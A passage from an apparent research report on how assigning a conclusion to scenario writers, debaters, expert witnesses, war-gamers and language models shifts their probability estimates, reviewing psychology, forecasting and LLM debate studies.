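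For AI, that is a difference of about 13.3 in log-odds, roughly 25 times the larger of the two changes in Kokotajlo's estimates after AI 2040 came out. Anchoring may not explain all of it, because the second version changed both the form of the answer and the examples. People answering in percentages also tend to use whole numbers, and 1 percent is a very high figure for a rare event. Most respondents probably had no settled probability for either question. Professional forecasters should do better, but when a workshop polls its participants on an unfamiliar catastrophe, their answers could easily reflect the design of the questionnaire rather than what they believe.

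Language models have the same weakness. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) reported that anchoring was common among the models tested and that the usual remedies did not remove it, although step-by-step reasoning helped somewhat. Lou and Sun, in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, found that telling a model to ignore the anchor was not enough and that giving it information from several angles worked better. Developers have since replaced the models in both studies, so the size of the effect may have changed. A team would still be unwise to draft its scenario with a model and then ask for a probability in the same conversation, because the assigned ending is part of the text the model works from.

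### Explaining how something could happen

Most scenario briefs fix an event rather than a number, so the experiments on explanation are more relevant to them. Ross, Lepper and colleagues (1977), in *Social Explanation and Social Expectation*, gave participants the case history of a clinical patient and asked them to explain an event in the patient's later life, such as a suicide or a run for political office. Some participants believed the event had happened until the experimenters told them that no information about the patient's later life existed. Others knew from the start that the event was hypothetical. In both cases, explaining the event made people judge it more likely.

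The participants who knew the event was hypothetical were in much the same position as scenario writers. They had learned nothing new about the patient, and nobody had deceived them, but the explanation they had invented still affected their estimate.

Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, found a similar result just before the 1976 US presidential election. People who had imagined Gerald Ford winning thought a Ford victory more likely than people who had imagined Jimmy Carter winning did. The two groups faced the same election and differed only in their assigned ending, which is close to the control that the AI scenarios lack. Carroll attributed the result to availability, the tendency to judge an event likely if examples of it come to mind easily. The simulation heuristic, discussed earlier with scenario scrutiny, is closely related.

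Koehler (1991) reviewed this research in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* and argued that the tasks all require people to treat a hypothesis as true for a while. During that time, they see the whole problem in terms of the hypothesis, interpret ambiguous evidence to fit it, and let it guide their search for new evidence. When they are later asked for a probability, they don't fully return to their earlier view of the problem. Koehler's account resembles selective accessibility but doesn't require that people first be given a number, and it describes an exercise with an assigned conclusion almost exactly.

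Explaining a second outcome can undo much of the bias towards the first. Hirt and Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, asked people to explain either one outcome or two before judging how likely the outcomes were. Explaining a second outcome reduced the bias even when it was not the opposite of the first. This worked only if people found the alternative plausible. Writing a second ending for AI 2027 may therefore have reduced its writers' bias a little, but only to the extent that they could take that ending seriously.

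These experiments establish the direction of the effect, and that it requires neither deception nor a wish to win. None of them shows that a scenario writer's estimate will move far. The participants worked for minutes on subjects where they had limited knowledge and few firm opinions.

### Support theory

Tversky and Koehler (1994) gave a formal account of why detail can raise a probability, in *Support Theory*. The theory holds that people judge descriptions of events, not the events themselves. Each description has some amount of support, s, which is the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. The judged probability of A rather than B is

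P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

Suppose A is a general description, such as "the bridge is late", and A₁ and A₂ are two specific ways in which it could be late that together cover every case. The theory says that

s(A) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂).

Spelling out the cases that a general description covers can bring more evidence to mind, because it reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked, and it should not bring less. In one of Tversky and Koehler's experiments, people put the chance that a randomly chosen death had a natural cause at 58 percent. Others judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their figures of 22, 18 and 33 percent added up to 73 percent.

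The bridge engineer from earlier in the report shows how this could affect a scenario writer. She starts with a 20 percent chance of delay, which we can represent as one unit of support for delay and four for finishing on time, since 1/(1 + 4) = 20 percent. After she spends a week writing about late steel, wet weather and a strike, support for delay doubles to two units. Support for finishing on time stays at four, because nobody asked her to spell out how that would happen. Her estimate rises to 2/(2 + 4), or about 33 percent. If she then spends a week writing about how the bridge could be finished on time, and that support doubles too, her estimate returns to 2/(2 + 8) = 20 percent.

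Some of the increase may be justified, since a person who had forgotten about strikes should change their estimate on remembering them. We can't tell from the theory alone whether the first or second estimate is closer to the truth. But the theory implies that an estimate will depend on which outcome is described in more detail, and when the conclusion is assigned, nearly all the detail is about that outcome.

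### Tetlock's experts and the total above 100 percent

Philip Tetlock tested the effect of scenarios on people who forecast for a living. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he recruited 284 professionals who commented or advised on politics and economics and collected 82,361 forecasts from them over two decades (Tschoegl and Armstrong, 2007, *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment*). He sorted the experts along a scale from "hedgehogs", who explain the world with one big theory, to "foxes", who combine many smaller ideas and tolerate uncertainty. Foxes usually forecast better than hedgehogs.

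Scenario exercises were an exception. Around the time of a referendum on independence for Quebec, Tetlock asked experts how likely Canada was to break up. He then had them divide the possible futures into many branches, with different election results, referendum results, economic conditions and levels of bitterness, and give each branch a probability. He ran another exercise on the Japanese economy.

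For the simple Canadian question, the experts' probabilities added up to about 1, as they should when the outcomes cannot occur together and cover every possibility. *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* (Collins) reports that the probabilities for the branches added up to 1.58 on average and 2.09 among the foxes. Foxes who specialised in the topic were the worst affected, according to Econlib (2006). They found something believable in one branch after another. Hedgehogs made less of this mistake because they dismissed the strange branches, though the exercise did little to open their minds.

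The experts also raised their probabilities for events that did not happen, so the error was not only arithmetical. Facilitators commonly end such an exercise by having people adjust their probabilities to total 1. After that adjustment, the foxes' probabilities did not return to their original values, and their accuracy fell to the hedgehogs' level.

An invented example shows why the adjustment can fail. Suppose an expert starts with a 70 percent chance that Canada stays together and a 30 percent chance that it breaks up. The expert then estimates the probabilities of a dozen ways it could break up, which add up to 139 percent, but leaves the chance of staying together at 70 percent. The total is now 209 percent. Dividing everything by 2.09 brings the total back to 100 percent but doesn't remove the bias, because the chance that Canada stays together has fallen from 70 percent to about one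 in three.

Tetlock's experts had no assigned conclusion and considered many futures, so in that respect their task was fairer than most of the exercises in this report. Considering many futures also exposed their error, because their probabilities could be added up and the total was too high. A team that develops a single ending reports at most one probability, so readers can't use a total to check whether it is too high.

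A similar problem seems to arise in judgments about history. In *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (2001), Tetlock and Lebow asked specialists in world politics how easily past events could have turned out differently. Experts with strong theories and a preference for settled explanations were more likely to reject alternative outcomes. Working through "what if" scenarios could make experts more open to them, but those who put more effort into exploring alternatives also risked assigning too much probability to too many of them.

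### Eight likely steps

Support theory concerns how likely people judge an outcome to be. A reader can also calculate the chance of one particular story by multiplying its steps, as with the ten-step story earlier in the report. For eight steps, each with an 85 percent chance once the previous ones have happened, the result is

0.85<sup>8</sup> ≈ 0.27.

People tend to overestimate the chance that every step in a chain will happen, even when they know the odds of each step. Tversky and Kahneman describe a study by Maya Bar-Hillel in which most people chose to bet on drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that was 90 percent red, putting each marble back, rather than on drawing one red marble from a bag that was half red. The single draw is slightly more likely to win, at 50 percent against 48 percent. Tversky and Kahneman think people anchor on the chance of one step and don't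 reduce it enough for the whole chain.

The outcome may still be much more likely than the story, because other routes can lead to it. Suppose that whenever one of the eight planned steps fails, some other event has a 50 percent chance of making up for it. Each stage then has a 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.925 chance of success, and the chance of completing all eight is 0.925<sup>8</sup>, or about 54 percent, compared with 27 percent for the original story.

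Multiplying the chances of successive stages can produce a misleading estimate. In August 2015, the election forecaster Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages in *Donald Trump's Six Stages of Doom*. With a 50 percent chance at each stage, Trump's overall chance came to about 2 percent. Trump won the nomination. One surprising result doesn't prove a forecast wrong, but the figures for the later stages deserved more scrutiny, because a candidate who has survived several stages is probably stronger than anyone thought at the beginning and should have a better chance at the next.

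Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, has called this way of reaching a low number the multiple-stage fallacy. People list many stages, underestimate how much passing the early ones should change their view of the later ones, and overlook other routes to the same outcome. In the eight-step example, if the first step has an 85 percent chance and each later step has a 95 percent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has a 59 percent chance instead of 27.

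Either side can abuse the method. An author assigned to make a catastrophe seem plausible can write eight convincing steps and leave readers to judge each one separately. A critic assigned to make it seem unlikely can divide it into 16 steps, give each a probability of 85 percent and get a combined probability of about 7 percent.

### When work on a story lowers the estimate

Working on a story can make its ending seem less likely, rather than more, if the story is hard to write. Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (1985) showed this with an invented disease in *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease*. Participants who imagined having easily pictured symptoms, such as headaches and muscle aches, thought they were more likely to catch it. Those who tried to imagine vague symptoms, such as an inflamed liver, thought they were less likely to catch it than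 people who had imagined nothing.

This is the psychological version of the argument for scenario scrutiny, in which a failed attempt to write a success story counts against the policy. The AI Futures Project similarly suggests that supporters of a modest policy look for a future in which it makes a difference, then ask how likely that future is and whether they had to twist their usual expectations "into a pretzel" to get there. A writer who notices the twisting may finish the exercise more doubtful than before.

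Difficulty is an unreliable guide, however. Tversky and Kahneman observed that an expedition can seem extremely dangerous because its planners can easily picture disasters, while a real danger that nobody can picture gets no weight. People with a fixed ending also can't respond to difficulty by changing the ending. They have to keep going until they find a route, and by then the early difficulty may seem less important.

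Working with several scenarios can also help people who are too sure of their estimates. In most of the studies that Tversky and Kahneman summarised, people gave ranges that should have contained the true value 98 percent of the time, yet about 30 percent of the true values fell outside. Schoemaker (1993), in *Multiple Scenario Development*, reported experiments in which people tended to widen their ranges after working with several scenarios. A single story with one ending could also widen a range if the ending was outside it, but it could equally pull the best estimate towards that ending.

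This is consistent with Tetlock's result. People may give too little probability to a possibility they have never considered and too much to one they have spent a week on, so whether an exercise improves a forecast depends partly on where the forecaster began. The foxes in Tetlock's study were already considering many possibilities, and their forecasts stood to suffer the most from considering more.

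### Two kinds of training in a forecasting tournament

The Good Judgment Project gave scenarios a fairer practical test. The project, co-led by Tetlock, was one of five university teams in a forecasting tournament funded by IARPA, the American intelligence services' research agency. In the first year, it randomly assigned volunteers to scenario training, probability training or no training (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014, *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*). Each course took about 45 minutes, and the comparison covered 1,593 people and 85 questions, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012.

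Scenario training taught forecasters to think of new futures, consider more possibilities and draw decision trees. It also warned them against predicting too much change and against giving mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that add up to more than 1, the two errors Tetlock's experts had made. Probability training taught them to start from how often similar events had happened, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence.

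The project scored forecasts with the Brier score, the sum of the squared differences between the forecast and what happened. It runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for a completely wrong one. A forecaster who gives an event a 90 percent chance scores 0.02 if it happens and 1.62 if it doesn't.

Forecasters with scenario training were more accurate than those with none, and forecasters with probability training were more accurate still. Among people who worked alone on questions open for at least a month, the average score in the first week (lower is better) was 0.41 with scenario training, 0.44 with no training and 0.40 with probability training. In the middle two weeks, the scenario-trained and untrained groups both averaged 0.40, while the group with probability training averaged 0.36. Considering more possibilities may help most when a forecaster first sees a question, though the tournament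 wasn't designed to settle that.

For the second year the project kept only the probability training. But Collins, drawing on a later analysis of four years of the tournament, reports in *Better forecasting* that both kinds of training improved forecasts by about 10 percent. On either account, scenario thinking with the right warnings did not damage forecasts and probably improved them. This is evidence against treating Tetlock's Canadian result as a reason to avoid scenarios altogether.

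But these forecasters did not have to reach a particular ending. They could abandon a future as soon as it looked unlikely, they could change their forecasts until the question closed, and they knew they would be scored against what happened. The writers of a scenario set in 2040 have only one of these advantages, the freedom to revise, and an assigned conclusion limits it.

### Which experiments resemble an assigned conclusion?

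The experiments in which the effect is most certain are not the ones that most resemble a scenario exercise.

| Experiment | What did participants receive? | Was there a comparison with a different number or outcome? | Main difference from an exercise with an assigned conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel of fortune and trial judges | A number | Yes | Nobody had to explain why the number might be right |
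| Ross and colleagues' patients | An event to explain | Yes | Short task about a stranger |
| Carroll's election | A winner to imagine | Yes | Short task, with no detailed route to the ending |
| Tetlock's experts on Canada | Many branches to judge | No; the same experts also answered the simple question | No single ending to defend |
| Good Judgment Project | A course in scenario thinking | No; others had different training or none | Forecasters aimed for accuracy and received scores |

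Ross and Carroll come closest, because their participants worked on an outcome that somebody else had chosen and then gave their own estimates. But those participants spent a few minutes on a case history, far less than a year on AI 2040, and the extra time could move estimates in either direction. Longer work gives writers more reasons for the ending, which support theory suggests should raise the probability they assign it, but also more chances to notice what is wrong with their story. Kokotajlo's estimate for the arrival of advanced AI moved away from 2027 while he was writing about 2027, but everything else he learned during that time could have outweighed any explanation effect.

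It is also unclear whether colleagues who share an assignment would correct one another or might give one another more reasons for the same ending. The participants in Ross's and Carroll's experiments had nobody to convince, whereas a red team or a debater usually has someone to convince and a reason to want the assigned side to win.

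## Does arguing an assigned side change what the advocate believes?

Debaters at international tournaments are randomly assigned a side, have an audience to convince, and want to win. This makes them a better stand-in for a red team than people who spend a few minutes explaining a stranger's life. Random assignment also allows a comparison between similar groups assigned opposite conclusions, which the AI scenarios lack. Economists use the term "self-persuasion" for a form of drift in which arguing a side moves the advocate's own beliefs towards it.

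### Four tournaments and 19 motions

Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022), in *Self-Persuasion*, surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at tournaments in Munich and Rotterdam in 2019 and at two online tournaments in 2020 and 2021. The subjects of the 19 motions included freedom of movement in the European Union, geoengineering and the break-up of big technology companies. In each debate, two teams argued for the motion (the proposition) and two against it (the opposition). Once the organisers had announced the motion and the sides, debaters had 15 minutes to prepare without looking anything up.

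The debaters answered questions at the start of the tournament, just before each debate, and when it ended about an hour later. Some questions concerned facts that would help one side. For a motion regretting freedom of movement, for example, debaters gave the probability that more than 35 percent of British people in a 2018 survey thought Europe's border-free area did the United Kingdom more harm than good. They also estimated how likely the proposition side was to win at least half of the debates on the same motion in other rooms. This measures confidence in the side's case, because the debater's own performance doesn't affect those results. They also divided up to 10 euros between a neutral charity and one connected with the motion.

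The economists paid for accuracy on the first two kinds of question. Each answer gave the debater a chance of winning a prize, and the chance fell with the square of the error. A debater who thought a statement 70 percent likely had a 79 percent chance of the prize if they said so, and a 75 percent chance if they said 90 percent. Exaggerating for the team therefore lowered the chance of winning, and nobody on the other side saw the answers. Private answers with money at stake may reveal drift in a debater's beliefs, which speeches can't do because they are one-sided by design.

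At the start of the tournament, debaters who would later argue for a motion gave the same answers about the facts as those who would argue against it. After 15 minutes of preparation, the two groups' answers differed.

| What debaters reported | Gap between the sides before the debate | Gap after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of facts that help the proposition | 7.2 points | 5.1 points |
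| Probability that the proposition wins in most other rooms | 5.9 points | 7.9 points |
| Donation, on a scale of nine steps | 0.10 steps | 0.20 steps |

About half of the apparent rise in confidence comes from a change in who answered. Only the online debaters answered the confidence question after the debate, and their gap was already 6.9 points before it. The remaining rise of about one point could easily be due to chance. The donation result is weak because the gap before the debate could also easily be due to chance and came entirely from the in-person tournaments. Online debaters got the donation question last, found it the most complicated, and had little time left for it.

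These effects are modest compared with those in laboratory studies. The three gaps before the debate average 0.18 standard deviations, about a fifth of the 0.87 average that Schwardmann and colleagues calculated for seven earlier studies of people with something to argue or sell. The near-zero donation result pulls the tournament average down, but even the gap in factual beliefs alone, at 0.26, is only about 30 percent of the laboratory average. The economists suspect that the laboratory effects are larger because journals prefer large effects and researchers choose subjects on which people's views are easy to change.

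The effect is modest, but a quarter of an hour on an assigned side divided the debaters' factual beliefs more than their political leanings did, which separated them by 4.6 points. Most of the debaters were fairly liberal students, however, and politics would probably divide a random sample of voters more.

### Money, experience and an hour of counterarguments

At the online tournaments, the economists offered prizes of 5 euros for some questions and 50 for others. The larger prize did not narrow the gap in factual beliefs, which was 7.5 points with the small prize and 8.1 with the large one. The gap in confidence fell from 9.0 points to 5.0, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out chance. The tournament judges, who answered the same factual questions without having a side, had a 69 percent chance of winning the prize, compared with about 65 percent for the debaters. With 50 euros at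 stake, self-persuasion therefore cost a debater about 2 euros on average.

On factual questions, the gap was 10 points among debaters with less than the median years of experience and about 4 among those with more. The most successful debaters had a similarly small gap. But neither the more experienced nor the most successful debaters showed less self-persuasion when judging whether their side would win elsewhere, so debaters may learn to distrust convenient facts and still overrate their case.

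After hearing each other's arguments, debaters assigned to opposite sides moved only slightly closer together in their factual beliefs, and the change could be due to chance. They did listen, because the average number of opposing arguments they could name rose from 2.8 to 3.5 during the online debates. The experiment had about a 79 percent chance of detecting a halving of the gap between the two sides, so it could have missed a smaller reduction. Over the same hour, the gap between left-leaning and right-leaning debaters, which nobody was competing to defend, shrank from 4.6 points to 1.4.

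At the end of the online tournaments, the economists repeated the factual questions from the opening survey. The effect was still about 80 percent as large as it had been just after the debates, although the debaters had since argued at least one unrelated motion. Nobody followed the debaters after the tournaments ended.

The debating community already knows about the problem. The tournament judges, most of them longtime debaters, predicted a 10.5-point gap in factual beliefs online, where the actual gap was 7.8 points, and they predicted the gap in confidence almost exactly. These gaps appeared even though the debaters' colleagues expected them, so knowing about drift may not protect a scenario team from it.

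The gap varied widely between motions. On a motion about using private military companies against terrorism, the gap in factual beliefs was more than three times the average. On one about taking over empty homes during a housing shortage, it went in the opposite direction, though figures for single motions are imprecise. Motions with a large gap on one measure did not usually have a large gap on the others. An organiser therefore can't assume that a particular scenario will produce an average amount of drift.

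### Why advocates come to believe their case

One explanation is that the debaters searched more for arguments on their own side. During preparation, they came up with an average of almost one more argument for their side than for the other, and half an argument more among those they rated very strong. Someone who spends 15 minutes looking for reasons on one side will find more reasons there, whichever side is right. The debaters needed to discount this surplus to reach the correct conclusion, but they seem not to have done so fully.

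Thompson and Loewenstein (1992), in *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict*, studied wage negotiations in which failing to agree led to a strike that cost both parties money. Negotiators' ideas of a fair wage favoured their own side, and they remembered the facts of the dispute unevenly.

Schwardmann and colleagues estimated that the imbalance in the number of arguments for each side could account for 14 percent of the gap in factual beliefs, 44 percent in confidence and 58 percent in donations, although there was hardly any gap in donations. Most of the effect on factual beliefs therefore came from something else, or from features of the search that a count misses, such as how persuasive each argument seemed to the person who thought of it. The explanation effect may also have contributed, since preparing a case means explaining how it could be true.

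Another explanation is that advocates come to believe their side because belief makes them more persuasive. Some psychologists think people deceive themselves in order to deceive others better, because a sincere speaker gives fewer signs of discomfort. In the tournaments, judges gave slightly higher scores to debaters whose initial beliefs happened to fit the side they later drew. Sides were drawn at random, so good preparation can't explain the fit. But the relationship between fit and score was weak enough that chance might explain it. Even if the relationship is real, it shows that belief helps a speaker, but not that speakers come to believe things because it helps.

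Language models show a similar pattern. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) first recorded how four models answered 145 questions without a correct answer, mostly moral dilemmas. The models then debated the questions, and won more often when arguing for their original answer. But another model, comparing the arguments in pairs, rated those against the original answer more highly, especially for clarity and relevance.

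An organiser who picks the most convincing red team may therefore pick one that has come to believe its assigned conclusion, or already believed it.

### The same file, read for different clients

People on opposite sides can also reach different estimates from identical evidence. In a bargaining experiment by Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995), pairs negotiated over a lawsuit in which a motorcyclist wanted $100,000 from a driver. Both people in each pair read the same 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case, and each knew the other had read them. They predicted what the judge had awarded and named the settlement they thought fair. In an earlier experiment in the same series, people on the claimant's side predicted an award about $14,500 higher than people on the defendant's side did.

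The 1995 experiment changed the timing, so that some participants learned their role before they read the file and others only afterwards. The pairs who knew their roles while reading disagreed more and failed to settle more often. This suggests that much of the bias arises while people interpret the evidence, and that people who have already read a file as neutrals have less room to distort it. A scenario team could likewise study the evidence and write down its estimates before learning its assigned conclusion.

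Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment on computers and largely confirmed it, but with weaker effects. The difference fell from 1.09 to 0.65 standard deviations for the fair settlement and from 0.93 to 0.39 for the judge's award, to about half the original size on average. If the effects in the other laboratory studies shrank as much in replication, the debating result would be about 40 percent of the laboratory average instead of a fifth, and the contrast between students in a laboratory and experienced debaters would be much less striking.

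Legal training does not seem to remove the bias. Stark and Milyavsky report that in earlier experiments, both lawyers and law students were overconfident on average when they represented a client, and their judgements of what would be fair favoured that client.

Unlike advocates, who know they are supposed to take a side, expert witnesses are supposed to be impartial. For *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess offenders, and led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*, the researchers made this convincing by having the experts attend a two-day workshop, return weeks later to meet a real lawyer, and score what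 they thought were a few cases from a large batch. All the experts received the same four files.

The experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores, by up to 0.85 standard deviations, though not every expert was biased. On a 40-point checklist for psychopathy, their average was about three points higher in each of the three main cases, according to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*. When the researchers paired each prosecution expert with each defence expert, the prosecution expert's score was more than six points higher in nearly a third of the pairs. The experts differed less on a second instrument, which relies more on fixed criteria and less on judgement.

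Knowing who the client was shifted these experts' scores in the client's favour, even though nobody had asked them to argue for anything. This should worry anyone who writes a scenario for a sponsor with an obvious preferred ending. But the result is weaker evidence of drift than the debaters' answers, because the experts received no reward for accuracy and some may have reported scores more favourable to the client than they privately believed.

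In real trials, the effect of being assigned a side is harder to isolate because lawyers choose their experts. *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* notes that field studies have repeatedly found partiality but can't establish its cause. Working for the client may make an expert partial, or the lawyer may have picked someone who already leaned that way. The same doubt applies to scenario exercises whenever an organiser recruits people who are sympathetic to the assigned ending, since they could have held their high estimates before the exercise began.

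In a German experiment, the assigned side had a clearer effect on which evidence people selected than on their overall judgments. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, asked 159 psychologists and psychology students to judge the credibility of an abuse allegation in a deliberately ambiguous case. Participants believed that the defence, the alleged victim's lawyer or the court had hired them. Their average credibility ratings were about 20, 27 and 28 out of 100 respectively, a difference that just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. But when they listed the evidence they found most compelling, those working for the defence chose significantly more points against the allegation than those working for the alleged victim's lawyer.

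Half of the participants also used a method from intelligence work, in which analysts list competing hypotheses in a table and mark whether each piece of evidence is consistent with each one. The method made no significant difference to the ratings or to the choice of evidence. Of the 31 people who used it on behalf of the defence, 26 still cited only evidence against the allegation.

### Language models with a side to defend

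Researchers can assign a side to a language model as often as they like and ask for its opinion before and after it argues. The later opinion is harder to interpret, because a model that was just told to argue for a claim may keep arguing for it when asked for its own view.

Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, ran 60 policy debates between ten models and had each model privately estimate its chance of winning after every speech. The two sides' chances should add up to 100 percent, so the estimates should average 50 percent. They averaged 72.9 percent after the opening speeches and 83.3 percent after the closing ones, and in 61.7 percent of the debates both models put their chances above 75 percent. When models debated copies of themselves and were told their chance was exactly 50 percent, their average estimate still rose to 57.1 percent by the end.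 Human college debaters in an earlier study averaged 65 percent. But these estimates measure confidence in winning, and a debater can expect to win with a case it considers false. The human tournaments avoided this problem by asking debaters about debates in other rooms and about facts.

An experiment with no opponent comes closer to testing self-persuasion. Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, had OpenAI's GPT-4o write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin and then rate him as a leader. They told the model to ignore the essay and rely on its broad knowledge, but its ratings still followed the essay. The average ratings after the two kinds of essay differed by about 1.8 standard deviations when the researchers assigned the side, and by 2.3 when they told the model it could choose.

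People usually change their attitudes more after making an argument they believe they chose to make, and the effect of choice here is similar. The large effect without any choice does not fit that pattern. The most likely reason for it is that a model predicts text from the text that came before, so a page of praise makes further praise more probable. Whatever the cause, the result supports the earlier warning against asking a model for a probability in the conversation where it drafted the scenario.

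When models debate each other, they can be swayed by their own arguments or by their opponent's. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5 changed its stated position in 54.7 percent of cases after debating moral and safety questions, and Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 24.9 percent. Each model was trying to convince the other, so these figures don't separate the two effects. Just reading long political texts also changed some answers, in 27.2 percent of cases for Grok 4.

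Newer experiments give less clear results. Siahkamari, Nguyen and MacNeil (2026), in *To Manipulate or Not*, ran 480 conversations about the cause of climate change between GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, in every combination. Only one model in each conversation was assigned a position to argue. On a scale where 6 means full agreement that humans are the main cause, models assigned to argue for natural causes averaged 2.6, and those assigned to argue for human causes averaged 5.9. They gave these ratings before the conversation began, so the gap came from the assigned role and not from arguing.

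Twenty rounds of argument then moved the two groups closer together, to 3.9 and 5.2, whereas self-persuasion would have moved them further apart. The pattern also depended on the model. When Luna had the assigned position, it moved on average towards human causes, while Gemini did not move or moved the other way. Luna's ratings without an assigned position were already close to 6, so it may have just failed to maintain the position it was assigned.

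Models sometimes argue against the side they were assigned. *Competing Influence in LLM Populations* (2026) describes simulated campaigns in which models argued for and against various claims. On contested subjects they followed their instructions in at least 76 percent of messages. But when a model was told to promote a false claim about the MMR vaccine, 97 percent of its messages argued that the claim was false. A human debater would have argued the assigned side anyway. An organiser who asks a model for a red team's case should therefore check which side the result supports. A refusal to argue the assigned side may also reflect the state of the evidence.

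### How far might a scenario estimate move?

The debating result gives a starting point for judging the size of drift in a scenario exercise, provided that it carries over to much lower probabilities. A 7-point gap centred on 50 percent runs from 46.5 to 53.5 percent. In log-odds this is

ln(0.535/0.465) − ln(0.465/0.535) ≈ 0.14 + 0.14 = 0.28.

Suppose a team would otherwise give its assigned ending a 5 percent chance, or odds of about 0.053. A shift of 0.28 multiplies the odds by e<sup>0.28</sup>, or 1.32. The new odds are about 0.070, and the new probability is about 6.5 percent.

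This calculation assumes that drift is the same size in log-odds wherever the estimate starts. That is more sensible than adding seven points to every estimate, but the tournaments did not test it. The debaters' factual estimates averaged around 55 percent, far from the probabilities people argue over for extinction or a treaty between the United States and China.

The figure of 0.28 also needs two corrections. First, it compares people on opposite sides, but readers need to know how far one team has moved from where it would have been with no assignment. The tournament judges' factual beliefs lay roughly midway between those of the two sides, so each side had probably moved by about half the gap. Second, a seven-point gap is a larger shift in log-odds away from 50 percent, where many individual answers lay. Allowing for their spread raises the whole gap to about 0.4. With both corrections,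 one side's shift is about 0.2, enough to move an estimate of 5 percent to about 6 percent.

| Assumed drift | Shift in log-odds | What 5 percent becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Half the debaters' gap, centred on 50 percent | 0.14 | 5.7% |
| The debaters' whole gap, centred on 50 percent | 0.28 | 6.5% |
| Seven points, whatever the starting estimate | 0.95 | 12% |
| A gap of average laboratory size (roughly 25 points) | 1.02 | 13% |

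A shift of 0.28 would be hard to notice. Kokotajlo's estimate for Plan A moved by 0.22 within weeks of publication, apparently in response to the news. The larger shifts in the table would matter a good deal to a government deciding how much to spend on a risk.

Scenario writers may work for weeks where debaters prepare for 15 minutes, and other differences between them could make the effect on belief larger or smaller. Scenario writers often publish under their own names, and their subject leaves more to judgement than a survey statistic does, which could strengthen the effect, since the forensic experts were most biased where more was left to judgement. But scenario writers can also look things up, and they don't win a contest by leaving out the weaknesses in their story. Debaters also know that their side was assigned at random, whereas a team whose sponsor chose the ending may reasonably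 suspect that the sponsor had grounds for it, and raise its estimate for that reason as well.

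## What does war-gaming show about steered exercises?

Organisers can steer a war game even though its players have opponents, which a scenario writer working alone does not. Each side's decisions change what the other faces, so in principle nobody can write the ending in advance. Robert Rubel, then head of war-gaming at the US Naval War College, warns in *The Epistemology of War Gaming* (2006) that amateurs and con artists can produce large, expensive and apparently successful games that are worthless or misleading. He also warns that people who have invested heavily in a game have little incentive to criticise it.

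### Where organisers can fix the result

*Wargame Pathologies* (2004), by the American naval research organisation CNA, divides a game into ten elements, including its objectives, scenario, analysis and audience, and looks at how each can fail. An organiser who wants a particular result can get it most directly through the premise, the players' objectives, the rulings on their moves or the after-action report.

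The Naval War College's Global War Game of 2000 shows how a premise can produce a conclusion. The scenario began on the brink of war, and commanders had to act quickly to avoid catastrophic losses. A small group of experts played the national leadership, and the game's directors pressed them to make fast, aggressive decisions. The commanders struck first and won decisively, and the post-game assessment credited the computer networks that had sped up their decisions. Rubel, who observed the game, thought the national leadership had been too unrealistic to support that conclusion. A more hesitant government might never have let the commanders strike first.

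Umpires sometimes impose results for good reasons that a later reader can't see. In an example from Rubel, several ships of one type sink in two different games. The first game tests the ships' defences. The second tests how headquarters handle bad news, so the umpires sink some ships to create it. Anyone who compares only the losses will conclude that the ships are vulnerable.

In *The Three Witches of War Gaming* (2014), Stephen Downes-Martin, a researcher at the Naval War College, identifies three groups of senior people who can also press for changes to a game: the game director's superiors, the senior players and the sponsor, who may want to promote a preconceived answer. He once watched a retired three-star officer redesign a game while playing in it, which seriously damaged the results. He compares the sponsor's position with the conditions common in scientific fraud, where researchers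 think they already know the answer, are under career pressure and work in a field where nobody expects to reproduce a result exactly. If a superior insists on a change, Downes-Martin wants the game report to record who asked for it and what effect it had.

### The Japanese games before Midway

In the best-known story of a steered war game, a Japanese admiral overruled the dice a month before the Battle of Midway. The Naval War College Museum's *You Sank My Aircraft Carrier!* (2021) describes how senior commanders met aboard the battleship Yamato from 1 to 4 May 1942 to rehearse the capture of Midway, an American-held atoll. Rear Admiral Ugaki Matome, the fleet commander's chief of staff, ran the game. The player commanding the American forces sent bombers from Midway against the Japanese carriers, and an umpire's dice gave nine hits, enough to sink the Akagi and the Kaga. Ugaki reduced the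 hits to three, which saved the Akagi. The Kaga sank but reappeared in a later game about the next operation. In the real battle, American aircraft destroyed both ships on the first day.

Ugaki's ruling was more reasonable than the story suggests. Rubel and the museum both think there were good grounds for rejecting nine hits, because the bombers in the game were land-based aircraft that bombed from high altitude and rarely hit moving ships. At Midway, such bombers dropped dozens of bombs on the carriers and every one missed. Dive-bombers, which attack in a steep descent, did the damage.

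Rubel explains the general problem with a board game from a Naval War College course, in which a small fleet beat a larger one after five lucky rolls in a row. Each had a 20 percent chance, so the whole run had a chance of

0.2<sup>5</sup> = 0.00032,

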